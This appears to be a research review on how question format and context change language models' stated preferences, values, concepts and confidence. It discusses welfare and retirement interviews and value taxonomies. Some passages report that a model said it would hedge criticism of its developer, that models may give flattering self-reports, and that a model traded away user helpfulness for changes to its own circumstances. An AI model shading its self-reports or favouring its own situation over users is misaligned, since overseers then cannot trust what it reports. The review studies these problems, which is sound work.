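The models first compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty, interesting culture and life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context altered the choices significantly in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), about the rate expected by chance. The comparison with rewording is based on one model and few tests, but it suggests that checks for sensitivity to wording can miss a larger effect of context.

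The models then compared 50 outcomes based on those in *Utility Engineering*. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This is far higher than the correlations between Hung's dissimilar formats, but a list that runs from small sums of money to nuclear war is much easier to order consistently. Comparisons between closely ranked outcomes were less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

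Exchange rates changed more than ranks. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Random error would push this ratio above 1 even if context had no effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates. Rates in any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Hung suggests that these shifts are about as large as the format effect he found, but a ratio of exchange rates can't be directly compared with a share of variance.

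A change between contexts also differs in kind from a format effect. Someone who asks for a Reddit post may want the opinions of a typical Reddit user, and a model that supplies them is doing the task well. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. But their results show that leaving out the task does not give a neutral measurement. Compared with their average across the contexts, all five models leaned more towards richer countries when no task was stated and more towards poorer ones in video scripts.

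### Welfare assessments and retirement interviews

Developers already act on some of what models say about themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to interviewing its models before retiring them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic acted on both requests. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic tries to honour preferences that models express in these interviews but, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, does not promise to do so in every case.

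A standard interview makes models easier to compare, as long as the format influences all of them in the same way. Hung's three-way variance suggests that it often doesn't. He also ran a retirement interview, but it produced transcripts instead of scores, so nobody yet knows how well interviews agree with other formats.

For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, another Claude model held about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions, varying its style, persona and follow-up questions. Mythos 5.1 rated its circumstances at 4.41 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Its positions were very similar across interviews.

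Interviewers instructed to lead the model in a positive or a negative direction moved its average rating by 0.69 points. Anthropic describes this as robust, and the shift is small on a seven-point scale. But the averages for four recent Claude models ranged only from 4.38 to 4.66, a gap of 0.28. A change of interviewer could easily produce a difference of that size, so the models can be compared only if they are all interviewed the same way.

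Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 internal documents and a draft of the assessment in three further interviews, and the model rated its situation at 5 in all of them. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that similar material lowered that model's estimate of the chance that it deserves moral consideration from 41% to between 15% and 35%. He calls this "stacking the deck". New information can be a good reason to change an estimate, so the drop isn't necessarily a format effect, but the documents came from the company whose conduct was under discussion.

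A model could also recognise all these interviews as part of a welfare assessment. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* warns that Anthropic may mistake what a model says in that setting for its true view. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 during training, the model said it would hedge criticism of the company more because its audience was also its trainer. In 93.9% of its responses in the automated interviews, it noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic suggests that the model could have learned this caveat, too, from discussions of the problem in its training data.

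Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, has also interviewed Claude models. It found that Claude Mythos Preview's reports of its task preferences were largely consistent but only weakly predicted its behaviour, according to the summary in *Eleos AI Research*. Its founder, Robert Long, told podcast host Rodriguez that he does not dismiss models' claims about their welfare, but that "there are reasons to wonder".

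Anthropic also uses formats other than interviews, but mostly to study different topics. In one test, Mythos 5.1 chose between a change to its own circumstances and a benefit to users. It gave up some helpfulness in exchange for the change in 25% of trades, but in many of these it argued that the change would also help users. Excluding those responses reduced the figure to 13%. A choice can look like concern for the model's own welfare when the model's stated reason is something else.

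The interviews and the trades overlap on at least one subject, the ability to end conversations. Anthropic could compare answers from the two formats on that subject, and add other formats such as Hung's ramps, before treating an answer as a settled preference. These checks matter most when acting on a preference would be expensive, or would harm someone if the answer were wrong. Keeping a retired model's weights is cheap by comparison, and the case for it rests partly on uncertainty about whether models have interests. Hung's coefficient of zero for weight deletion weakens claims that one model minds deletion more than another, but it does little to weaken the case for keeping the weights.

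## Asking models to list and name their values and skills

In most formats compared so far, the researcher supplies the items and the model rates, ranks or chooses among them. A closed list can leave out what matters most to the respondent, as Schuman and Presser's job card did. To avoid this, a researcher can use free listing, or let the model write about something else and then name the values in the text. Both methods let unexpected items appear, but their results also depend on how a model writes a list and how the researcher reduces thousands of words to a few categories.

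### How a model writes a list

A model writes each item of a list as a continuation of the items before it. After "accuracy, efficiency", a word like "reliability" is more likely than it would have been at the start. The items are therefore not independent evidence of the model's values.

Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked eight models to name animals. Two listed animals only in alphabetical order, and the researchers excluded both from that part of the analysis. If such a list stops after twenty animals, it leaves out zebras because of the alphabetical order, even though the model can name them. The remaining models named similar animals in longer runs than people did.

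Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) gave the animal task to five small open-weight models in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, and similar items also came in clusters. For four of the models, they used a tool that translates a model's hidden states into the words it is likely to produce. At each step, they counted how many of the 25 most active words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As this number fell, the model became more likely to switch category. Before the model named the first animal in a new category, a word related to that category, such as "water", also became more active. Altering the hidden states made switches to a chosen category more likely, so these patterns help to cause the switches.

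This is good evidence that categories affect how a model produces a list. An item's position may therefore depend on which category came first and how soon the model ran out of examples, as well as on the item's importance.

### Length, examples and order

Suppose a model has two clusters of value words, one about competence and one about care. It starts with competence 60% of the time, and after each word it stays in the same cluster 80% of the time. The chance that a list contains no care words is then

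0.6 × 0.8^(*n* − 1)

for a list of *n* words, which is 38% for three words and 8% for ten. A researcher who asked for three values would often report that the model doesn't mention kindness, while one who asked for ten would rarely do so.

Asking for a longer list can also force variety. A model asked for ten values in one list will usually avoid repeating itself, but it may say "honesty" every time if asked for a single value in each of ten conversations. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses prompts that ask for one random day of the week, two different days, or all of them. Only the first two prompts can reveal a favourite, because any model that knows the days of the week should give the same seven for the third.

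In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), models produced random numbers either one at a time or in lists of 10 or 35. The researchers pooled the answers and scored how well 100 numbers fitted the intended distribution. Lists of 10 raised the score of Nemotron-3 Super 120B by 17.12 points and that of Ministral-3 3B by 14.32, while lists of 35 lowered the score of Llama-3.2-1B by 3.81. When asked for more than 35 numbers, models reliably skipped some or stopped early. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also found that the number of items per request was critical when models listed complete responses to creative tasks. Any choice of list length therefore affects the results, and the best length differs between models and tasks.

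An example in a prompt can influence a list much as an item the model has already written can, since both come before the next item. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied the influence of earlier items by asking GPT-4o for ten fitness products, one at a time, in each of 99 conversations, and by asking 99 people. They classified each idea by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, so an idea could add up to three new categories. People and GPT-4o both added only about one per idea.

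The researchers attribute this to fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones, but a model that drew each idea independently from the same narrow range would produce a similar result. Better evidence comes from a second procedure, which reduced fixation by having the model write short titles for all its ideas, revise them to be more different, and only then expand them. This is the closest these studies come to comparing top-down listing, which plans the whole list first, with bottom-up listing, which adds one item at a time. But the instruction to make the titles different may have mattered more than the planning.

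The order of information in a prompt can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't change the prompt's meaning. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used problems with several valid solutions, and separately reversed the order of the declared options and the order of the excluded ones. It reports that search order shapes which solution a model gives by default. A request to list one's values also has many acceptable answers, so a researcher who supplies headings should vary the order of those headings too.

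### ValueLex: asking for value words

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, used free listing to look for values that questionnaires designed for people might miss. Their method, ValueLex, assumes that a group's important values become single words in its language. It had four steps:

1. The researchers gave more than 30 models 15 prompts, such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system". They counted each combination of a model and its sampling settings as a respondent, for a total of 525.
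2. They used fixed rules and GPT-4 to extract value words from the answers. This produced 43,884 words but only 197 different terms.
3. They used factor analysis to find words that tended to appear together, and then grouped words by similarity of meaning.
4. GPT-4 named the groups.

The three main groups were Competence (including accuracy and efficiency), Character (empathy and kindness) and Integrity (fairness and transparency). Biedma and colleagues concluded that language models have a structured but non-human value system.

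The 525 respondents are far from independent. Changing a model's temperature doesn't change its training, and even separate conversations with one model are much more alike than separate people. In the fitness experiment, the ideas from 99 people covered 208 combinations of categories, while those from 99 conversations with GPT-4o covered 89. Deng and colleagues also took the first ideas from groups of ten respondents. These covered an average of 14.29 categories for people, 8.71 for GPT-4o and 4.22 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten ideas must cover at least three categories, so the newer model's first ideas were nearly all of the same kind.

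Survey statisticians correct for similar respondents with the formula

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the number of respondents, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. ValueLex has roughly 20 respondents per model. If their answers correlated at 0.8, the 525 would be worth only about 32 independent respondents, which is very few for finding relationships among 197 words.

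The prompts may also have influenced the vocabulary. None of the 15 prompts mentions a particular value, but eight address the respondent as a language model. Accuracy is a more natural answer than family to a question about the values that guide a language model's responses. Biedma and colleagues did not report results separately for the two kinds of prompt.

The wording can't be the whole explanation, because base models gave very different answers in the same procedure. They produced 564 different terms, including family, money and faith, from only 11,652 words, and the groups these terms formed resembled Schwartz's human values. Assistant training therefore appears to narrow the vocabulary considerably. The base models may not have been describing themselves, though, since they can answer in almost any voice.

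Another problem with the factor analysis is that words can appear together simply because of how models write lists. The invented model with two clusters would tend to put competence words in some short lists and care words in others. Factor analysis could then find two groups, even if the model gave both equal weight in everything else it did.

GPT-4 was one of the models questioned in the study, and it also helped to extract the words and named the groups. The names can hide much of what the groups contain. Character, for example, includes both patriotism and environmentalism. GPT-4 also scored a follow-up test in which models completed 50 sentences. The researchers had chosen the sentence openings, such as "Being transparent..." and "Misinformation...", partly to bring out the values they had already found. The follow-up therefore gives little independent support for the three groups.

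### The Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach: inferring values from text

A model asked directly for its values may leave some out or give a flattering list. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, therefore inferred values from answers to other questions. They used language models to identify values in text from four collections, then merged near-duplicates until 123 values remained. They wrote a question for each value, usually a request for advice about a dilemma, and put all 123 questions to 693 subjects. An automatic scorer rated the answers for every value.

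Principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together, produced five factors: Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality.

The 693 subjects were 33 models, each given 21 different instructions. One instruction told the model to be a helpful assistant. The other 20, used for about 95% of the subjects, each gave the model a value to role-play, such as a desire to have an exciting life or to obey all rules and laws. Most of these values came from Schwartz's theory.

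This could have produced some of the factors. If models told to want excitement recommend adventure and boldness and give less weight to stability, those scores will move together across all 33 models. Adventure, boldness and low stability all belong to the Risk-Taking factor. The analysis may show which values models associate when they play a part, which is different from showing which values vary between models in ordinary use.

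The number of factors was also partly a choice. The plot normally used to decide it suggested five or six, and Ye and colleagues kept five because they were reliable. They removed some values to make the factors clearer and more reliable, which partly explains the high reliability of the final factors.

They then tested the structure on data they had set aside. On one common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9, the five factors scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. On another measure, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's system (0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11). Neither system describes these data well, though the new one may describe them better than Schwartz's.

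Ye and colleagues also examined the words from ValueLex and found none close enough to Achievement, Self-Direction or Hedonism, three of Schwartz's values. They attribute this to direct questioning and report that their own method captured all three. However, they counted a value as missing if no word passed a fixed threshold for similar meaning. The ValueLex words from base models included "independence" and "leisure", which a person might well match with Self-Direction and Hedonism.

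The examples of what the new method captured can also be read another way. Ye and colleagues classed one of them, encouragement to take a challenging course for the sake of a career, as Achievement. A model could give that advice because the user wants a better career, without valuing achievement itself.

The new method is not fully independent of direct listing either, since 745 of the 1,183 different terms the researchers started with appeared in the ValueLex collection. The method's scorer, ValueLlama, found no value in nearly half of the free answers in the STONIC experiment. It did much better on short statements in an earlier paper by the same group, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which reports that it judged whether a statement was relevant to a value with 90.0% accuracy.

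### Values in the Wild: coding real conversations

Anthropic analysed what Claude wrote for its users instead of asking it test questions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values the assistant showed in each conversation, using a prompt that did not suggest any particular values.

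The result was 3,307 different values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. Software grouped them by meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, then five domains. Practical values made up 31.4% of all mentions, followed by Epistemic (22.2%), Social (21.4%), Protective (13.9%) and Personal (11.1%).

There are five domains because the researchers asked for five. The procedure also aimed to shrink the list by a similar proportion at each level, so the choice of five also partly determined the sizes of the middle levels. A model drafted names for the clusters and the researchers edited them. The domains are a convenient summary, but they aren't evidence that Claude's values naturally fall into five kinds.

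The conversations are much more varied than ValueLex's respondents, but the percentages depend on what users asked about. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when it gave relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when it discussed controversial events. If more users had asked about relationships that week, the Social share might have been higher even though the model was the same.

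The prompt used to code conversations for values also affects the results. In one conversation from a public ChatGPT collection, a user asked for shorter product titles and the assistant supplied them. The main prompt yielded helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A second prompt, limited to values the assistant explicitly stated, yielded none. Both results are reasonable, but the first treats doing the task as evidence of valuing it. A prayer written at a user's request raises the same difficulty, because religious devotion shapes the text whether or not the model holds that value.

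Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in conversations with Claude. Human reviewers accepted the extracted values in 98.8% of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations and judged labels the model had already supplied. They might also have accepted a different set of labels. The researchers did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another.

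### What the three taxonomies share

The three studies differ at almost every step:

| | ValueLex | Psycho-Lexical Approach | Values in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the values | Direct requests for value words | Four collections of text, including ValueLex | Real conversations with Claude |
| What it counted | 525 combinations of model and settings | 693 combinations of model and instruction | 308,210 conversations |
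| Values named in advance | None, but eight prompts mention being a language model | A value assigned to 660 of the 693 subjects | None |
| Number of top groups | Three, from a statistical rule | Five, from a plot and reliability | Five, set in advance |

Despite these differences, accuracy, efficiency, professionalism and transparency appear in all three studies. The overlap isn't limited to one company's models, because neither of the first two studies tested Claude. It also doesn't depend entirely on asking a model to describe itself, since the Anthropic study coded what Claude had written for its users. The base models' very different lists suggest that the shared words come largely from assistant training.

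The categories match much less. ValueLex puts accuracy and efficiency under Competence, while the Psycho-Lexical Approach puts accuracy under Social Responsibility and efficiency under Rule-Following. Transparency is under Integrity in ValueLex and under Social Responsibility in the Psycho-Lexical Approach. The evidence is therefore considerably stronger for a common vocabulary than for any one set of categories.

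The most distinctive categories also tend to match the methods that produced them. Risk-Taking is a main factor only in the study where some models were told to want an exciting life. The Anthropic study includes a domain called Protective values, and its conversations included requests for harmful content that Claude resisted.

The studies disagree about whether the values conflict. Biedma and colleagues found no inherent conflict between their dimensions, while Ye and colleagues found that Risk-Taking correlated negatively with Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality. Format may also explain this difference, since a model can list both kindness and efficiency without giving anything up, but one told to seek excitement will probably give less cautious advice.

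The shared vocabulary may reflect how assistants behave, how training has taught them to describe assistants, or which words language models use when they label text. The three studies can't separate these explanations because a language model helped to identify or name the values in all of them. A generic-subject control, which asks for the same list about AI assistants in general, would help test the second explanation.

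### Lists of skills

Researchers have used similar methods to list what models can do. In 2024, Aniket Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 name the skill needed for each of a large set of mathematics problems and merge the names into broader skills. Models solved more problems when they were first shown worked examples that used the matching skill. The labels were therefore useful for choosing examples, which is a firmer test than whether they look sensible. But the labels may describe the problems better than they describe the model, and a different grouping might have worked as well.

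*Automated Capability Discovery* (Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune, 2025) added a test of each proposed skill, so that a model's claim to be good at something is checked against its performance. One model, called the scientist, invents tasks for a subject, which can be another model or itself. The subject attempts the tasks, an automatic judge scores the attempts, and software groups the tasks into broader areas of success and failure.

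Testing still does not remove the effects of listing, because the subject can only succeed or fail at tasks that the scientist proposes. The scientist also sees some earlier tasks when it invents new ones, so if it begins with many word puzzles, the final map may contain several kinds of word puzzle and little about some other field. Running several scientists on the same subject would help show which areas depend on the scientist. Grouping and naming tasks raises the same questions as grouping and naming values, and in both cases researchers can check whether the clusters are stable.

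A different approach is to let a model work normally and then label the skills it used. In *GuidedSampling* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B wrote 100 solutions to each programming question, and a larger model named the main concept in each solution. On average, the 100 solutions to a question used only 2.75 different concepts. Treating them as 100 independent demonstrations would greatly overstate how much of the model's ability they cover. The model might be able to use other methods but rarely do so unless a prompt suggests them.

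A skill's absence from a model's list is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested how well 34 models could recall lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs nominated for an award. Without extended reasoning, no model scored above 37% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items. Scores were much higher when the models could read the relevant Wikipedia page, so their main difficulty was recalling the facts rather than arranging them in a list.

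The facts in that test were fairly obscure, and a model may recall its own common skills more easily. A researcher can still use the same remedy, which is to ask for an open list first, then name further skills and have the model attempt each one. The second step can find abilities that the list missed, but it is again limited to skills the researcher thought to include.

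## Whether a model's categories agree across sorting and rating tasks

The studies that grouped models' values and skills found different categories, but they also used different texts and prompts, which may explain the difference. Cognitive psychologists avoid this problem by giving respondents the same items in several tasks and checking whether the same groups appear in each. They often use everyday objects such as hammers and tortoises because respondents have little reason to give flattering answers about them.

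### Turning answers into a map

Each of these tasks gives a distance between every pair of concepts:

| Task | What the respondent does | Two concepts are close when |
|---|---|---|
| Feature listing | Lists the properties of each concept | Their lists share many properties |
| Pairwise rating | Rates the similarity of two concepts, often from 1 to 7 | The rating is high |
| Triplet choice | Picks which of two words is closer in meaning to a third | Respondents often pick one as the closer match to the other |
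| Sorting | Puts cards into groups | Many people put them in the same group |

A common way to measure similarity from feature lists is to divide the number of shared features by the square root of the product of the two words' feature counts. If a hammer has four features, an axe has nine and they share three, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. Triplet choices contain no numbers, so an algorithm places the words in a space and moves them until the distances predict the choices as well as possible.

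Researchers can then compare the maps from two tasks with the squared Procrustes correlation. Imagine printing each map on a transparent sheet, then sliding, turning, flipping and resizing one sheet until its concepts lie as close as possible to the same concepts on the other. The correlation is

1 − (squared distances that remain between matching concepts) / (squared distances of the concepts from the centre of the target map)

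If these sums are 28 and 100, the result is 0.72, and the maps share 72% of their variance.

### Thirty concepts in three tasks

The founding study for language models is *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), by Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues. It used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The human feature lists came from an earlier Belgian study in which Dutch speakers listed features and four raters judged which objects had them. For the other two tasks, 18 American online workers made 3,600 triplet choices in English, and ten rated all 435 pairs.

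The researchers gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3. It listed each concept's features five times, which produced 580 different features, and then answered a yes-or-no question about every combination of concept and feature.

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplet choices | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and pairwise ratings | 84% | Less than half |
| Triplet choices and pairwise ratings | 72% | Less than half |

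The human maps agreed well despite differences in task, language and population. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual "core" that stays much the same across tasks, and that a language model may lack one because it computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text.

GPT-3's feature map depended heavily on the yes-or-no questions. Its lists alone linked concepts to features in 786 of the 17,400 combinations, and one list wrongly included wings as a feature of an anvil. Adding the questions raised the number of links to 7,845 and produced a map that resembled the human maps more closely than the map from the unchecked lists did.

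### Did GPT-3 lack a conceptual core?

GPT-3's poor agreement came mainly from the rating task. The maps from its feature lists and triplet choices agreed with each other as well as the least similar pair of human maps did. Its feature map captured 78% to 89% of the variance in the three human maps and its triplet map captured 69% to 82%, but its rating map captured only 14% to 51%. GPT-3 may have had trouble expressing similarity as a number, even though it could answer other questions about the same objects.

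Newer models seem to rate words more like people do. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), models rated words from stories on ten aspects of meaning. The ratings from GPT-4, its successors and DeepSeek-V3 were all closer to people's than those from GPT-3.5. Repeating the procedure with identical prompts gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.89 between runs, so some disagreement between tasks will be noise even in newer models.

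Using only two domains also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the divide between tools and reptiles accounts for 90% of the spread in each of two maps, their squared Procrustes correlation will be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if the arrangements within each group are unrelated. The human maps separated the two groups strongly and showed comparatively little detail within them, so the 96% may mostly mean that people distinguish tools from reptiles in every task. The same problem affects GPT-3's 72%, and within each group its triplet map looked very different from the human one. Calculating the agreement separately for tools and for reptiles would be more informative.

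The human maps also pooled answers from many people, which averages out individual quirks. No individual did all three tasks, so the study doesn't show that one person's categories are more consistent than GPT-3's. Pooling probably matters less for the ratings, which had a reliability of 0.98, than for the triplets, where people agreed with each other only 75% of the time (chance is 50%).

Comparing one model with a crowd may still be reasonable, since a model learns from text by many people. *Card Sorting Simulator* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025) compared models' groupings with those made by 1,399 participants across 28 card-sorting studies. Asking a model for one grouping to represent all the participants could be more accurate than having it simulate each of them. The models reproduced the main groups fairly well but placed some cards in different groups than people did.

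A model's categories may also change between tasks because it is sensibly answering a different question. An orange is similar to a tennis ball in size and to a banana in kind. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues used triplets of 46 round objects and asked for the closer match in either size or kind. The instruction changed the similarity maps of both humans and models. When the prompt didn't specify size or kind, the models mostly judged by kind. A respondent with stable concepts can therefore produce different maps if two tasks lead it to interpret "similar" differently.

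### Looking for stable structure inside models

Researchers can also look for a core in a model's hidden states. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions paired with the words they define, followed by a new description to name. They measured the distances between the model's representations of the described concepts, then compared the pattern of distances with the one from prompts containing 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24.

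The same representations predicted human similarity ratings with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed position. This is evidence that concepts in a language model have some stable relations to one another. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) similarly finds that a concept's representations change with context while the relations among them remain consistent. But Xu and colleagues changed only the examples within one task, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms, their result is closer to reliability than to agreement between different methods.

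A model may also contain structure that its answers don't show. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues compared 32 small and mid-sized models with people on 2,539 triplets. They inferred one choice from the distances between words in the hidden states and asked the assistant versions to state another. These are the shares that matched the human majority for the assistant versions of Qwen 2.5:

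| Parameters | Choice inferred from hidden states | Stated choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 78% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 79% | 70% |
| 7 billion | 79% | 79% |

Individual people matched the majority 82% of the time on average. The smallest Qwen model's stated choices were no better than chance, although its hidden states contained much of the information needed to match people's choices. The hidden-state figures are slightly inflated because they come from the layer that agreed best with people. Even so, the gap shows that poor answers in one format are weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying categories. GPT-3's ratings may have failed for a similar reason.

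How much information a format records also matters. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on two tasks with the same 5,000 nouns. In one, the model chose the two words out of 16 most related to a given word. In the other, it wrote five associations of its own. Both tasks produced just over 600 usable answers per noun from each model, but the map from forced choice correlated 0.43 with the hidden states, compared with 0.18 for free association.

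The researchers attribute the difference to sparse data. Forced choice compares each noun with all the others, while free associations can be any word and often overlap little. Hidden states recorded from the free-association prompt still matched the forced-choice map better than the free-association map (0.46 against 0.20). The two formats can therefore disagree even if the model uses the same internal map for both. They may also measure different relations, since a dog is associated with a leash but is more similar to a wolf.

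### Listing members and recognising categories

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between open and closed tasks in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. They asked 365 Italian speakers and eight models to list members of 187 everyday categories, such as types of dog or pasta. For the best model, only 24% of the five most readily produced members matched those from people. But when the models were given up to ten examples from people, they identified the category 84% to 98% of the time.

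The low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the models' categories were wrong. For dogs, one model listed the German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, labrador and Siberian husky. People most readily named the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Both lists contain only dogs, but two of the five breeds differ. Some models did make errors, such as listing the calf as a type of leg.

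The recognition task was also easier than it sounds because many Italian examples contain the category's name. For example, *abete di Natale* (Christmas tree) contains *abete* (fir). When the models had to choose among 12 broader categories, such as plants or vehicles, accuracy fell to between 38% and 64%, even though there were fewer options. The models could often match an example to its nearest category without placing it correctly in a broader one.

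### Evidence from current models

No published study appears to have repeated all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks on a current model and compared the resulting maps. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open-weight models on a more varied set of 128 concepts. Models trained to follow instructions had more human-like maps. However, the study used only triplet choices, so it can't show whether a model's categories agree across tasks.

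*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on two tasks. In one, the models listed properties of abstract words such as "justice". In the other, they rated how strongly words related to dimensions such as emotion, colour and social life. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models' agreement with people was 78.4% of the maximum the human data allowed for ratings, but only 31.8% for lists. The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other internal states. Larger models gave more human-like ratings, but their lists were not reliably more human-like.

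These results suggest that format still matters a lot in newer models. But Chlapanis and colleagues compared models' answers on each task with human answers, and did not measure how well a model's lists agreed with its own ratings. A model could list properties differently from people and still have stable concepts.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), since updated to include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared models' answers across two formats. Eight models and 72 people rated 270 emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions, such as pleasantness and effort. In a separate task, models and people ranked the dimensions by how well they distinguish two emotions, such as anger and guilt. The researchers then checked how closely these rankings matched the differences in the scenario ratings. The average correlation was 0.55 for the best model and 0.06 for people, the reverse of what Suresh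 and colleagues found.

Part of the human inconsistency could be noise, since each scenario had fewer than four usable human ratings on average and agreement between raters was modest. The models' consistency could also come from a stereotype about each emotion word, because the rating prompts named the emotion the scenario was supposed to cause. When the researchers removed the word, the models still separated the emotions more sharply than people did, though less sharply than before. Comparing ratings and rankings again without the emotion word would help show whether the models' consistency comes only from the stereotype.

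## What models say they can do, checked against their performance

Consistent answers, such as the models' ratings and rankings of emotions, can still be wrong. Reports of ability are easier to check, because a researcher can set the task and count how often the model succeeds. When two question formats produce conflicting figures, the researcher can compare both with the measured success rate to see which is closer.

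### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it states a 70% chance of success. It discriminates well if it states higher chances for the tasks it gets right than for those it gets wrong.

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and calculates

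ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a model's confidence is higher on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a model gets four of five easy questions right and one of five hard ones. These are four ways in which it might report its confidence:

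| Format and answers | Easy questions | Hard questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages that match its accuracy | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Percentages crowded near the top | 95% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Low, medium or high, scored as 25%, 50% and 75% | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no, scored as 100% and 0% | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Crowding near the top of a percentage scale ruins calibration but not discrimination, which is the ability to separate easy questions from hard ones. The word "medium" is right on average but doesn't separate the two.

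In practice, one measure can improve while the other gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three training methods cut the ECE from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while the AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models' stated confidence became more realistic on average but less useful for spotting mistakes.

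### Predicting success on programming tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable Claude models made better predictions than less capable ones, but the other two families showed no such trend.

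In a second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for a task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see the results of its earlier jobs.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, but its stated chances of success fell much less and remained far too high. It had corrected its overconfidence in its decisions but largely not in its stated probabilities. GPT-4.1 changed neither its decisions nor its estimates much, and made almost no profit.

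Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. When a success gains as much as a failure loses, a player indifferent to risk should accept any job with more than a 50% chance of success, while a cautious player waits for better odds. The paper found that every model's decisions were roughly rational given its stated probabilities. This is good evidence that the probabilities are related to what the models do, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, since a cautious player with inflated estimates can still make sensible decisions.

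In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls allowed for each, and estimated their chance of success again after every call. The researchers expected the predictions to improve, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail improved early on, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence had risen faster on the tasks they went on to solve. How well a model seemed to know its limits could therefore depend on when the researcher asked.

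### Solving a problem or delegating it

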